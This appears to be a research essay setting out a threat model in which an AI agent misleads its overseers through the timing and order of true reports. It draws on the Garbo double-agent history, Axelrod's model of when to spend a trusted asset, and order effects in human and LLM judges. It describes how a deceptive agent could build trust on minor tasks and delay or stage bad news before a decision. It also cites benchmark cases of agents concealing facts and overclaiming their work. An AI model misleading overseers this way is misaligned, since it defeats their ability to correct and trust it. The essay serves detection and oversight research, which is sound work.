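# Misleading AI overseers through the timing and order of disclosure

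## What misleading by timing means

An AI agent is a system, now usually a large language model with access to tools, that carries out a task in many steps and reports on what it did. An overseer is the person, team or automated monitor that reviews the agent's work and can approve, correct or stop it. Overseers see only part of that work, so they learn much of what they know about it from the agent's reports. Those reports can mislead even when every sentence in them is true, because the timing and order of the evidence affect what an overseer believes and does.

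The threat model describes how an AI could mislead its overseers through timing and what that would require. It draws on military history, economics and AI research, none of which supplies the whole model. People have misled each other this way, most famously through the wartime double agent Garbo, some of whose accurate reports reached German intelligence too late to use. Economic models predict when someone with bad news will hold it back. AI researchers have recorded agents leaving known facts out of their reports, which is a related but different behaviour.

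### Four times and a lag

Suppose a company has an agent test its payroll software before each release. On Friday a programmer makes a change that lets one customer read another's records. On Monday the agent runs a test that exposes the fault. On Wednesday a manager who has heard of no problems approves the release. On Thursday the agent reports the fault, with a correct description and the failing test attached.

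Friday is the *event time*, when the thing that matters happened. Monday is the *knowledge time*, when the agent obtained evidence of it. Wednesday is the *decision time*, when the overseer must act. The evidence is less useful after that. Thursday is the *disclosure time*, when the overseer received the evidence. The *disclosure lag* is disclosure time minus knowledge time, here three days. It is counted from Monday rather than Friday because the agent had nothing to report over the weekend.

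A lag does harm when the decision time falls between the knowledge time and the disclosure time, however short the lag is. Ten minutes is enough if the approval happens within them, while a three-day lag from Saturday to Tuesday would have done no harm, since the manager would still have had the evidence on Wednesday. Evidence disclosed after the decision still has some value, because the company can withdraw the release on Thursday, though strangers may already have read the records.

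The record of an agent's run shows the earliest possible knowledge time. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares agents' reports with what the agents had seen and done, measures this time in turns. An agent writes its whole message at turn *t* before the code in that message runs, so the result can count as known at turn *t* + 1 at the earliest. But the agent may not understand the evidence when it receives it. If the failing test was in the agent's input from Monday and the agent missed its importance until Thursday, the three-day delay is innocent.

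### Neighbouring cases

Small changes to the example produce different kinds of conduct.

| Kind of conduct | What happens in the example | Is every statement true? |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed disclosure | The agent could report the fault on Monday and deliberately waits until Thursday | Yes |
| Staged disclosure | The agent reports the passing tests first and the fault last, to keep the manager confident | Yes |
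| Falsification | The agent reports on Tuesday that the test passed, or alters the test record | No |
| Permanent omission | The agent never mentions the fault | Yes |
| Innocent lateness | The agent sends its report on Monday and the report waits in a queue until Thursday | Yes |

A reviewer who only checks whether each of the agent's statements is true will catch falsification but nothing else in the table. Lateness depends on how two times compare, and the report may not include either of them. Thursday's message describes the fault correctly, and sending it on Monday would not have made it more accurate.

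The same check also misses omissions. In one case from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), an agent stated that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program. Every number in its statement was true, but it had never opened 85 of the modules, and this appears only in the transcript of its actions. Few benchmarks test for misleading statements of this kind. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, surveyed 50 benchmarks of deception by language models and found that all of them test for fabricated content, nine test for omission, and three touch on true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis. They suggest that tests for omission are rare partly because they have to specify what the model should have said. A test for late disclosure also has to specify when the model should have said it.

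An auditor who compares the test record with the reports on Friday can find a permanent omission, but after a delayed disclosure the same auditor finds a complete and accurate file. With staged disclosure, the agent can report everything by Tuesday night, in time for the decision, and still shape the manager's view through the order of the reports. *JANUS* (2026), a study of how language models distort true facts, draws on older psychology research into paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression, and on findings that the order of arguments changes how important they seem.

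Innocent and deliberate behavior are hardest to tell apart when a disclosure is late, because disclosures can be late for ordinary and even good reasons. A careful tester reruns a failing test before raising an alarm. An agent that condenses a week's work into one summary reports Monday's finding on Friday without meaning to delay it. Sometimes the software leaves no room for a remark. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) gave models conflicting guidance and examined the 887 runs in which they resolved the conflict by calling a tool. In 876 of those runs, the model wrote no accompanying text. The study attributes this to the response format rather than to any choice by the model to withhold an explanation.

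The overseer may also already have the evidence in records it has not yet read properly. The AI company Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had gained unauthorized access to real-world systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic states in its assessment of the incidents that its model Claude never attempted to conceal evidence of its actions. *Deviant Machines* (2026), an analysis of misconduct by AI systems, points out that the company's first scan still missed one of four incidents.

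### What deliberate delay would require

An agent can mislead by timing only if it knows something the manager doesn't. If the manager's own screen shows the failing test on Monday, the lag is zero whatever the agent does. Agents often have such private knowledge in practice. Zhang and colleagues observe that users often see an agent's account of its work and little of the work itself.

Misleading by timing also requires influence over the reporting channel, such as control over when a message goes out or what else it contains. Automatically forwarding every test result removes most of that influence. AI companies have the same kind of influence over what they report to the public. *Deviant Machines* notes that the company running an agent decides what goes into the record, how to label it and when outsiders learn of it.

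The AI also needs some idea of when decisions are made. A release calendar or a notice that the approval has gone through would be enough, so the AI doesn't need to forecast the timing.

Finally, delaying disclosure has to serve a goal, which can be as mundane as finishing on schedule. *DecepEval* (2026), another benchmark of agent deception, describes an agent that learned that its authorization for a release was no longer valid. Acting on this would have delayed the release entry and forfeited a reward, so the agent cited the old authorization and did not mention the change.

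Without any one of these four conditions, deliberate delay either fails or works by luck. The conditions fit a more general account in *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang et al., 2025), a survey of the field, which traces deception to an incentive, a capability and a trigger in the environment, such as a gap in supervision. The goal that delay serves is the incentive, a sense of when decisions are made is part of the capability, and private knowledge combined with some control over the channel amounts to a gap in supervision. An agent that meets all four conditions could mislead by timing, but whether it does is an empirical question.

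### Intent

Whether the agent delayed disclosure on purpose matters to anyone assigning blame and to developers choosing a remedy. Shi and colleagues argue that when misleading output is a side effect of training, developers should improve the training signals. When a model selects the output to advance an objective, they argue that developers should constrain that objective and limit what the model knows about its own situation.

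Intent matters much less for detection. On Wednesday the manager is just as badly off whether the agent waited on purpose or the report sat in a queue. An overseer can therefore start by measuring the lag between two timestamps and investigate motive afterwards. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of agents that must balance honesty, confidentiality and task completion, similarly notes that when agents reason their way to a convenient belief, this weakens the case for calling them deceptive in the strict sense but does not reduce the impact of what they do.

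A pattern across many reports can be evidence of motive, though a single late report is not enough. Chen and colleagues propose three observable marks of strategic behaviour: it becomes more likely as the reward for it grows, it recurs in similar contexts, and it changes what the receiver does. For timing, this means comparing how long an agent takes to report good and bad news. If, release after release, the agent passes on good news within the hour and bad news just after the approval, queues and chance are poor explanations.

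### Which definitions of deception cover the case

Researchers disagree about whether to call the Monday-to-Thursday case deception, assuming the agent waited on purpose, and the disagreement affects what their tests measure.

The narrowest definitions require a false statement. Chen and colleagues call this the semantic view and object that it leaves out other ways of misleading. This view excludes the case, since the agent said nothing about the fault until Thursday and then told the truth. Some studies adopt a wider definition but measure the narrow one. *Trilemma* defines deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief but counts false claims, meaning concrete statements that the agent's own information contradicts, so its count would not include the manager's two days without news.

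Many philosophers hold that deception requires intent but not a false statement. James Edwin Mahon, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, gives the traditional definition as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Under this definition, silence can count as deception. The best-known formal definition in AI research comes from Ward and colleagues (2023). *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) notes that they define deception in terms of beliefs and intentions in causal models of games.

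On this view the answer depends on what the manager believed on Wednesday. If every failed test normally brings a message within the hour, the manager will take silence to mean that the tests passed, and the agent's delay maintains that false belief. Fallis, in *Lying and omissions*, holds that not speaking may even be a lie where the context makes silence a communication. If there is no such practice and the manager has no opinion about the tests, the delay keeps the manager ignorant without creating a false belief. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan count this as deception too, of a "negative" kind that includes preventing someone from acquiring a true belief. Mahon gives the example of hiding a section of the newspaper so that a reader misses the news of an earthquake. He also reports the objection that ignorance differs from error, and *Lying, deception, and related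 concepts* likewise distinguishes withholding information from deceiving.

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception by its effect, as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The definition does not require that the system literally have beliefs or goals. Because the inducement must be systematic, a single late report does not count as deception, but a regular pattern of late reports does if it leaves the overseer with false beliefs.

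*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) fits the single case better. It adapts William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki's definition from the biology of animal signals, which has three conditions: a receiver registers something, Y, from a signaler; the receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaler and would be appropriate if Y meant X; and X is false. Searcy and Nowicki exclude withheld signals because nobody expects cooperation in most of the encounters they study, such as fights and mate choice. The paper includes them because people do want cooperation from an AI system. In the example, Y is the silence up to Wednesday, X is the absence of a serious fault, and the response is the approval. The benefit would be whatever the agent's objective rewards, perhaps a release on schedule, and without a benefit the silence would count as an error.

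Chen and colleagues build on this approach and add time. In their definition, a signal at step *t* leads the receiver to form a belief and then take an action that is rational given that belief. The signal is deceptive if the action benefits or could benefit the signaler and the belief differs from the signaler's own. They call deception sustained when, over many steps, the receiver's beliefs persistently diverge from reality to the signaler's advantage. The manager's belief is wrong from Monday to Thursday and then becomes correct. The definition does not settle whether a false belief lasting three days counts as persistent, although the approval happens during that time.

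Benchmarks need rules to decide such cases. Zhang and colleagues define concealment as leaving a known and material fact out of a report that implies completeness or calls for that fact. A status note on Tuesday that presented the testing as complete and omitted the fault would qualify. But a correction in the final account resolves the event, and only unresolved events make a run deceptive, so the run would not count as deceptive after Thursday's report. *Four Bridges* (2026), a game in which one agent knows which room is deadly, is stricter about actions. Proposing that room to another agent is still a deceptive act even if a warning comes before or after. For each misleading event, *AgentDecept* records the turn at which the agent learned the fact and the turns at which it misled. It doesn't record the turn at which the user had to act, so a correction that came in time to be useful scores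 the same as one that came too late.

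## True reports that arrive too late to use

Juan Pujol, a Spaniard who loathed Nazism, offered to spy for German intelligence in 1941 so that he could work against it. The Germans trained him in secret writing and told him to go to England and recruit spies. He went to Lisbon instead and made up his reports using a guidebook, reference works and magazines. In April 1942 the British brought him to London, where MI5, the domestic security service, paired him with a Spanish-speaking case officer, Tomás Harris. His codename was Garbo. MI5's *Agent GARBO* records that the two men wrote 315 letters averaging 2,000 words each, and that by 1944 they had invented 27 sub-agents as the supposed sources.

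Garbo became part of the Double-Cross System, through which MI5 controlled Germany's spies in Britain and used them to mislead Germany. MI5 recorded about 120 double agents, and a committee under John Masterman supervised the operation. People soon stop believing a spy who sends nothing true, so the agents also had to pass on real information. Early in the war, the officials who guarded that information were reluctant to release even fairly harmless items. Delaying true reports was a way around this problem. If a report about an operation arrived after the operation had begun, the Germans could see that it was right but could no longer do much with it.

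### The letter and the missed appointment

In November 1942, Allied troops landed in North Africa in Operation Torch. Garbo had written to the Germans that one of his agents, on the Clyde in Scotland, had seen a convoy of troopships and warships leave port in Mediterranean camouflage. Its description of the ships was accurate. The letter went by airmail with a postmark from well before the landings, but British intelligence held it back until the news was useless. The Germans replied, "we are sorry they arrived too late but your last reports were magnificent".

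The postmark mattered as much as the contents. The Germans could see from it that Garbo had written in time, which made slow post the natural explanation for the delay. They could work out how late the letter was from the dates of posting and arrival, but nothing on the envelope showed who had caused the delay.

By 1944 Garbo was sending nearly all his reports by radio, and the Germans had told him that they relied on him for news of the coming invasion of Europe. The Allies decided to let him warn the Germans, but too late for the warning to help. On 5 June he told them to stand by for an urgent message at 3 a.m. the next day. The message would report that troops at a camp in Southampton were drawing embarkation kit, including vomit bags, and showed every sign of being about to leave for France, but the German radio operator missed the 3 a.m. appointment.

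Accounts differ on how long the message then waited. In many retellings, the Germans replied at 8 a.m., five hours after the agreed time. In County Highway's *Operation Fortitude* (2024), they picked it up hours later, when the landings were already under way. MI5 gives no hour of receipt, but says German intelligence grasped the full significance of the missed message "the day after the invasion". The five-hour figure is therefore less certain than the missed appointment. Only part of the delay was deliberate, since the British chose 3 a.m. but had not arranged for the operator to be absent. His absence still helped them, because it let Garbo add details that were genuine but now out of date. He could also blame the Germans for the delay, and told them, "I cannot accept excuses or negligence."

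Three days after the landings, Garbo used the trust he had earned to deceive the Germans. Just after midnight on 9 June he began a transmission of two hours and two minutes, reporting a conference with his agents. He said that the First US Army Group under General Patton had not moved from south-east England, that the Normandy landings were a diversion, and that the main attack would come further north, in the Pas de Calais. The army group and its 11 divisions were invented for Operation Fortitude, the Allied plan to mislead the Germans about the invasion. According to MI5, the Germans believed the report so completely that they kept two armoured and 19 infantry divisions in the Pas de Calais through July and August. On 29 July they told Garbo that he had won the Iron Cross.

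### What the delay achieved

The message that kept those divisions in the wrong place was false, but the accurate late reports had helped make it believable. The Garbo case is good evidence that true reports can earn trust even when they arrive late, but not that late reporting alone can win a battle.

Garbo's late letter about the convoy left the Germans no worse off at the Torch landings than if he had never written it. A loyal spy would have given them a warning they could use, so their loss came from relying on him instead of someone better. That loss may have been considerable. MI5 cites the official history's judgement that the Germans, in Spain at least, were so flooded with reports from Garbo's network that they made no further attempt to infiltrate Britain. However, most of those reports were fiction or trivia, and only a small share were true reports sent too late.

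It is also impossible to say how much of Garbo's credibility came from late but true reports, because pure invention raised his standing too. MI5 made up a dangerous secret journey to the Isle of Wight for one imaginary sub-agent, and the Germans thought more highly of him for it. Garbo also used inventions to explain gaps in his reporting. When a sub-agent in Liverpool should have seen a major fleet movement, Garbo reported that the man had fallen ill. The British later invented the man's death, placed an obituary in the local newspaper, and persuaded the Germans to pay his widow a pension. Even the Torch letter depended on the false claim that one of Garbo's agents had watched the ships on the Clyde. An AI agent, by contrast, could delay a true report without inventing a witness, because it would really have the evidence.

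Historians also disagree about how far the deception reached. Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)*, an essay on wartime radio security, quotes David Kenyon's warning that even if the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service, believed something, the High Command did not necessarily believe it too. However, a post-war search of German records found 62 of Garbo's reports in the High Command's intelligence summaries during Fortitude. Hitler already thought the Pas de Calais was the most likely landing place, so Garbo had the easier task of confirming an existing belief rather than creating one.

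His handlers had their own reasons not to doubt him. Michael Howard, another historian whom Coldspur quotes, describes Abwehr officers abroad who felt they were justifying their posts as long as they supplied some information. The transmission of 9 June should have alarmed them. Terry Crowdy notes that Britain told its own agents in occupied Europe to keep transmissions under five minutes to avoid detection, yet Garbo had broadcast for two hours without being arrested. David Kahn writes that the apparent risk only persuaded the Germans that the message was important.

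### Scoring accuracy and scoring timeliness

The Germans made this mistake when they sent thanks for the Torch letter. They noticed that the reports were late but praised them for being right. A small calculation shows how much it can matter whether reports are judged by their accuracy or their timeliness. Its percentages are illustrative, not estimates for Garbo.

Suppose that a loyal source's reports are accurate 90% of the time, and an enemy-controlled source's are accurate 80% of the time because its controllers want it to be believed. A handler who starts with even odds that the source is loyal can use Bayes' rule to multiply those odds by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, for each accurate report. After 20 accurate reports, the odds are about 10.5 to 1 in favour of loyalty.

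Now suppose the handler counts a report as a success only if it is accurate and arrives in time to act on. Loyal sources succeed 60% of the time and controlled sources 10%. Each success multiplies the odds of loyalty by 6, and each failure multiplies them by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. If only two of the same 20 reports succeed, the odds are multiplied by 6² × (0.4/0.9)¹⁸, or about 1/60,000. A handler who was fairly sure the source was loyal should now be almost certain it is controlled.

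| What counts as a success | Loyal source | Controlled source | Successes in 20 reports | Odds of loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 90% | 80% | 20 | 10.5 to 1 |
| Accurate and in time to act | 60% | 10% | 2 | 1 to 60,000 |
| Accurate and in time to act, by slow post | 20% | 10% | 2 | 1 to 2 |

Each of the 18 late reports is evidence that the source is controlled, even though the reports are accurate. On these figures, 70% of a controlled source's reports are accurate but late, compared with 30% of a loyal source's. A handler who counted accurate late reports separately from inaccurate ones would put the odds that the source is loyal at about 1 to 117,000.

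Such extreme odds depend on two assumptions. One is that loyal sources usually report in time. Garbo's early letters travelled through Lisbon, supposedly carried by an airline pilot who could deliver them only when he flew. A loyal spy using that route might have been in time for only one decision in five. With that single change, shown in the table's last row, the odds become about 1 to 2, which is too weak to justify dismissing a source. A handler can learn little from the calculation without knowing how punctual an honest source would be on the same channel.

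The other assumption is independence, meaning that once the source's loyalty is given, one late report doesn't change the chance of another. A single slow courier would violate this by delaying several reports. If all 18 late reports were late for the same reason, they count as one observation, and the odds become 6 × 6 × 0.44, or 16 to 1 in favour of loyalty. The late reports outweigh the two timely ones only if they have at least five separate causes. The assumption is very weak for AI agents, because copies of one model share their training and often their software, and a fault in either could delay hundreds of reports at once. An overseer therefore has to group late reports by cause before running any statistical test on the lag.

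### When to spend a trusted source

Both calculations also assume that a controlled source behaves the same way whatever is at stake. The British instead let Garbo build up trust for two years and used it most heavily when the invasion came.

Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, worked out when such patience pays. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, treated double agents, cracked codes and new weapons as a single problem: using any of them for surprise risks exposing it, so the owner must choose between using it now and keeping it for something more important. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model and gave it this form:

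- *Stakes*: what a successful deception would gain on the present occasion. The owner knows today's stakes and how often high and low stakes occur, but not when the next high ones will come.
- *Stealth* (S): the probability that the asset will still be usable next time if the owner uses it now.
- *Persistence* (P): the same probability if the owner leaves it alone.
- *Discount rate* (w): the present worth of a gain that comes one period later, as a fraction of its full value.

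The owner picks a threshold and uses the asset whenever the stakes reach it. Let q be the chance that they do on any one occasion, and G the average gain when they do. The value of the asset, V, is then

V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV

The first term covers occasions when the owner uses the asset, takes the gain and may still have the asset afterwards. The second covers occasions when the owner waits. Solving for V gives

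V = qG / [1 − wP + qw(P − S)]

If the roll of a die sets the stakes, and w = 0.9, P = 0.8 and S = 0.4, an owner who acts on every roll has an asset worth 5.47. The best threshold is three. Acting only on a three or higher raises the asset's value to 5.77, while acting only on a six cuts it to 2.94, because the asset will probably be lost before a six comes up. Axelrod proved that a threshold rule is the best policy in this kind of model, though not in a broader class he also examined.

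The owner should be more patient when persistence is high, since little is lost by waiting, and should use the asset earlier and more often when stealth is high, because it will probably survive. Patience also makes sense when the stakes are rarely but enormously high. For example, if the six faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, with everything else unchanged, the owner should let the three lowest pass instead of the two lowest.

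Garbo fits the model well in most respects. MI5 controlled his network and could keep it running for years, and no other occasion was likely to matter as much as the invasion of France. But he had more stealth than a planner might have expected, since the lie about Calais didn't ruin him even when no attack came there. The Germans decorated him seven weeks after he told it, and his network went on misleading them after Pujol himself went into hiding that September.

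Below the threshold, a deceptive source that follows the rule behaves exactly as a loyal one would. Both are equally likely to send a prompt and accurate report, so such a report doesn't change the odds that the source is loyal. If an overseer starts with even odds, they remain even after twenty good reports on minor matters, or a thousand. Axelrod and Iliev similarly warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see when stakes are low or moderate. In the payroll example, an agent's prompt reports of spelling mistakes would be little evidence of how it would report a fault that could stop a release.

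Better detection lowers stealth, which makes the asset less valuable. At a persistence of 0.8, cutting stealth from 0.8 to 0.4 reduces the best attainable value from 12.50 to 5.77. But it also raises the best threshold for using the asset from one to three, so the remaining deceptions occur on more important occasions, and a clean record on small ones is weaker evidence of honesty. Axelrod warned in 1979 that the potential for surprise and deception might increase as observation technology improved.

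Overseers can also change the stakes. Axelrod observes that negotiators sometimes divide a treaty into stages of roughly equal importance, as in a phased withdrawal, so that breaking it is never worthwhile for either side. A company could likewise grant an agent authority in small steps instead of through one approval. Constant stakes don't guarantee honesty, because in the 2014 version of the model, an owner who faces them should use the asset as soon and for as long as possible. But the deception would then begin early, while the harm from each instance was still tolerable and the overseer had time to notice.

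The model prescribes what a rational owner should do and is not evidence that any AI agent does it. To follow the rule, an agent would have to recognise high stakes, care about gains beyond its present task, and expect to still be there to benefit from them. In the model, the owner cannot influence the stakes, but an agent that helps decide what work comes next might.

### Reports that can be checked

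An AI agent's overseer also often has something a spy's handlers lack, which is a record of every test the agent ran and every result it received. The Abwehr could not send someone to the Clyde to ask when Garbo's man had seen the convoy, and Garbo had invented both the man and his knowledge time. With a full record, the manager in the payroll example can see that the failing test result arrived on Monday, and doesn't need to infer the agent's honesty from its reputation. The Garbo case is a much weaker analogy where overseers have such a record and read it before they decide.

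The Germans sometimes had records as well, and ignored them. In the summer of 1944, the V-1 flying bombs they were firing at London were falling short. British double agents concealed this by over-reporting the hits north of the Thames. At one point in June they reported that only one in seven bombs had landed south of the river, when three-quarters had. Some of the bombs carried radio transmitters whose signals showed the Germans where they had come down, but the Germans believed their agents instead.

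With the V-2 rockets that followed, the British falsified the times. Their agents reported real damage in central London but gave it the time of an earlier rocket that had landed five to eight miles short. Anyone matching reports to launches would conclude that the short rocket had hit the centre. From mid-January to mid-February 1945, the average point of impact moved east, away from the centre, by a couple of miles a week. The Germans could check the locations of the damage against aerial photographs, but they depended on the agents for the times. An AI overseer is in the same position if its only timestamps were written by the agent it oversees.

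A team that runs many agents also lacks the resources to read every record before every decision, and it will be tempted to read the fewest records from the agents that have caused the least trouble. Records then go unread because an agent's earlier reports were accurate, so an agent with a long, clean history on small tasks could reach an important decision without anyone comparing its report to its log.

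## The order in which evidence arrives

An overseer who receives every piece of evidence can still reach the wrong decision because of the order in which it came. *Deception Maxims*, a 1980 CIA-sponsored study, advises deceivers to exploit this by keeping the enemy's wrong hypothesis alive as long as possible and leaving until last anything that would unmistakably reveal the truth. This *sequencing rule* is the military version of staged disclosure.

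### Evidence that fits two theories

The rule draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis's observation that people often treat evidence that fits their theory as proof of it, and overlook that it fits other theories just as well. In 1940, the British and Norwegians detected German ships moving towards Norway. They expected the ships to try to break through the British blockade and reach the Atlantic. The ships' early course matched that plan, but it also matched an invasion of Norway. The sightings were accurate, but they strengthened belief in the wrong theory, and the attack surprised both countries. Jervis thought the decision-makers should have been a bit less confident in their interpretation, though he didn't consider it foolish.

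The Germans made a similar mistake before the Torch landings. They saw an Allied convoy in the Mediterranean and took it as confirmation that the Allies were about to resupply Malta.

In both cases the evidence that could distinguish the two theories came late because the routes began the same way. A deceiver who can choose the order of events can delay such evidence on purpose. Jervis gives Hitler's territorial demands as an example. While Hitler demanded only ethnically German areas, his demands were consistent with both unlimited ambition and a limited wish to unite all Germans. His takeover of Czechoslovakia ruled out the limited aim and convinced the appeasers that he had to be stopped. Jervis wonders how Britain would have reacted if Hitler had left Czechoslovakia alone for a while and made his demands on Poland first.

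The payroll example shows how much order matters. Suppose the software either is sound and passes all 100 tests, or is faulty and fails exactly one. If the results arrive in random order, 50 passes in a row halve the odds of a fault, because a failing test would have had an even chance of appearing by then. If the agent chooses the order and saves any failure for last, the first 99 results will be passes whether or not the software is faulty, so they give the manager no evidence either way, even though each report is true.

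Staging is easiest when the overseer already believes what the agent wants them to believe. Military writers call the idea that it is easier to maintain an existing belief than to change it Magruder's principle, after the Confederate general John Magruder. The lie about Calais benefited from an existing belief. *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer, 1981) draws the same conclusion from experimental psychology. It cites a British attempt to discredit one of their own double agents so that the Germans would trust the others more. The Germans refused to believe that the double agent had changed sides, however blatantly he behaved.

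When a deceiver does have to change someone's mind, Heuer recommends opening with strong and obvious evidence and following it quickly with more. He thinks saving the dramatic evidence for the end is weaker, because the target may have ignored, forgotten or misread the earlier hints. The same reasoning applies to honest reports, so an agent that wants a confident manager to take a fault seriously should put the failing test at the top of its message.

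### What an ideal reader would conclude

The order of evidence does not affect the final beliefs of someone who updates by Bayes' rule and eventually sees all of it, provided the order itself carries no information. Each item multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, as in the calculation about Garbo's reports, and the product is the same in any order.

Suppose the manager starts with a belief of 0.5 that the release is safe, or odds of 1 to 1. A favourable item with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the odds to 4 to 1, or a belief of 0.8. An adverse item with a ratio of 1/4 then returns the odds to 1 to 1. If the adverse item comes first, the belief falls to 0.2, and the favourable item then returns it to 0.5.

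The two paths are far apart in the middle, so a manager who must decide after one item will probably approve the release at 0.8 and reject it at 0.2. Staging therefore works even against a perfect reasoner if a deadline falls partway through the sequence, because nobody can weigh an item that hasn't arrived.

### The belief-adjustment model

People who see everything can still be affected by order if they update in a biased way. The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed the best-known account of this in 1992. In their belief-adjustment model, a person starts from the current belief and adjusts it after each new item. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) describes the version that suits judgements about whether a single claim is true:

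C_new = C_old + w × s

C is the degree of belief, from 0 to 1, and s is the strength of the new item of evidence, from −1 to 1. The weight w is the current belief, C_old, when the item is adverse, and 1 − C_old when it is favourable. The full model also multiplies the weight by the person's sensitivity to that kind of evidence, which is 1 in the example below.

In this model, good news raises a belief by a fixed share of its distance from certainty, while bad news lowers it by a fixed share of its current strength. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) explain in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* that a stronger belief therefore loses more from bad news and gains less from good news.

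This example uses the same starting belief of 0.5, with one favourable and one adverse item, each of strength 0.6. If the favourable item comes first, belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 and then falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32. If the adverse item comes first, belief falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2 and then rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68.

| How the person updates | Order | After one item | After both |
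|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | Favourable first | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Bayes' rule | Adverse first | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Belief adjustment | Favourable first | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Belief adjustment | Adverse first | 0.20 | 0.68 |

The two methods agree after one item and differ only in how they handle the contradiction. Belief adjustment gives the last item too much influence, which psychologists call a *recency effect*. Whatever the starting belief, the gap between the final beliefs under the two orders equals the product of the two items' strengths, here 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Two weak items of strength 0.1 would produce a gap of 0.01. When all the items point the same way, the model predicts no order effect.

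A different bias leads to almost the same numbers. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* describes people who apply Bayes' rule but give too little weight to what they believed before. If the manager halves the logarithm of the prior odds at each step, the final beliefs are 0.33 and 0.67. In that model, people who give the prior its full weight show no order effect, even if they give too much or too little weight to the new evidence.

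These calculations show that the sequencing rule has limits. An agent that saves the fault for last gains if the manager decides at 0.8. But if the manager waits for all the evidence and updates as Hogarth and Einhorn describe, the same agent leaves the manager at 0.32, more worried than the evidence justifies. Bad news followed by good news would mislead such a manager more. An overseer therefore can't assume that a report is straightforward just because the bad news came early.

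### Order effects in people

Experiments broadly support the model for mixed evidence. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found significant recency effects when items conflicted, and the effects were larger when the conflicting items differed more in value. They persisted after participants received training meant to help them understand the task.

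Professionals show the pattern too. *Belief Revision in Accounting* (2005), a review of the field, describes the model as central to accounting research on order effects. In experiments with auditors, Tubbs, Messier and Knechel (1990) found a recency effect when the evidence was mixed and no order effect when it was consistent. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) describes similar findings in law and medicine. Jurors returned more guilty verdicts when they heard incriminating evidence late, even when instructed to withhold judgement until the end. Physicians' diagnoses differed depending on whether they saw the laboratory results or the physical examination first.

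Researchers are less sure of the effect's direction than of its existence. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* notes that some studies find the first opinion a person hears matters more, while others find the last does. Researchers often link the advantage of the first opinion, the *primacy effect*, to confirmation bias. The format of the task may also matter. In *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues tested the model's predictions for people who give a probability estimate after each item. A manager who reads a whole file and judges once may instead weigh the two items in the example against each other before adjusting, in which case the items cancel out and belief stays at 0.5.

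Intelligence analysts seem more prone to primacy, though the evidence on them is less formal. Heuer argues that analysts form a view early, while the evidence is still ambiguous, and then fit each new item into it. He cites an experiment by Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter in which people who had first seen a blurred picture were worse at recognising it even after it became clearer. Analysts and their organisations also have a stake in what they have already written, which discourages them from changing their view.

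Heuer found a real case in the American intelligence community's review of its performance before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. Analysts had hastily compared each day's report with the previous day's, without systematically considering the accumulated evidence. Heuer also repeated several psychology experiments with intelligence analysts and got the expected results, but these were small classroom demonstrations and he published no figures. They support his general account of bias more than they support any estimate of how much order matters to analysts.

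### Order effects in language models

Language models now judge other models' work and sometimes approve or block an agent's actions, so it matters whether the order of evidence affects their decisions. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) reports the most direct test of models in this role. Seven judge models each reviewed 98 consequential actions that agents had proposed, each with the relevant policy and conversation. The judges could allow the action, block it or refer it to the user. The experimenters then rearranged the parts of each case, usually into ten random orders, without changing the content.

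When the order of the evidence changed, six of the seven judges changed their decision on between 17% and 91% of the actions, and the seventh, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did so on 7%. Random variation between runs explains little of this, since repeating an identical file changed the first six judges' decisions on at most four of 97 actions. For the three most stable judges, all the changes were between allowing an action and blocking it. The experiment had no correct answers to compare with, so it shows that the judges were inconsistent but not which order misled them.

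Bessis and colleagues tested how language models judge evidence that arrives in stages. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with an incriminating part and an exonerating part, and asked for a guilt rating from 1 to 10. They varied the order of the two parts and whether the model also gave a rating after the first one. Each model completed 720 trials under each set of instructions, to match an earlier experiment with 120 people, including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers. Order had a robust effect on GPT-4o's ratings and a weaker one on GPT-5.2's. Instructions that stressed legal expertise, careful deliberation or explicit justification did not reliably remove the effect.

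*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that reversing the order of the parties and their arguments significantly changed models' legal decisions. A preference for whichever side came first did not fully explain the changes.

Evidence can also count for more when it comes first. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed the same item at position 1, 4, 7 or 10 in a list of ten and filled the other places with neutral material. In four of the model configurations tested, the item changed the model's belief more when it came first. This doesn't contradict the recency effect that people show with conflicting evidence, because the neutral material didn't conflict with the item.

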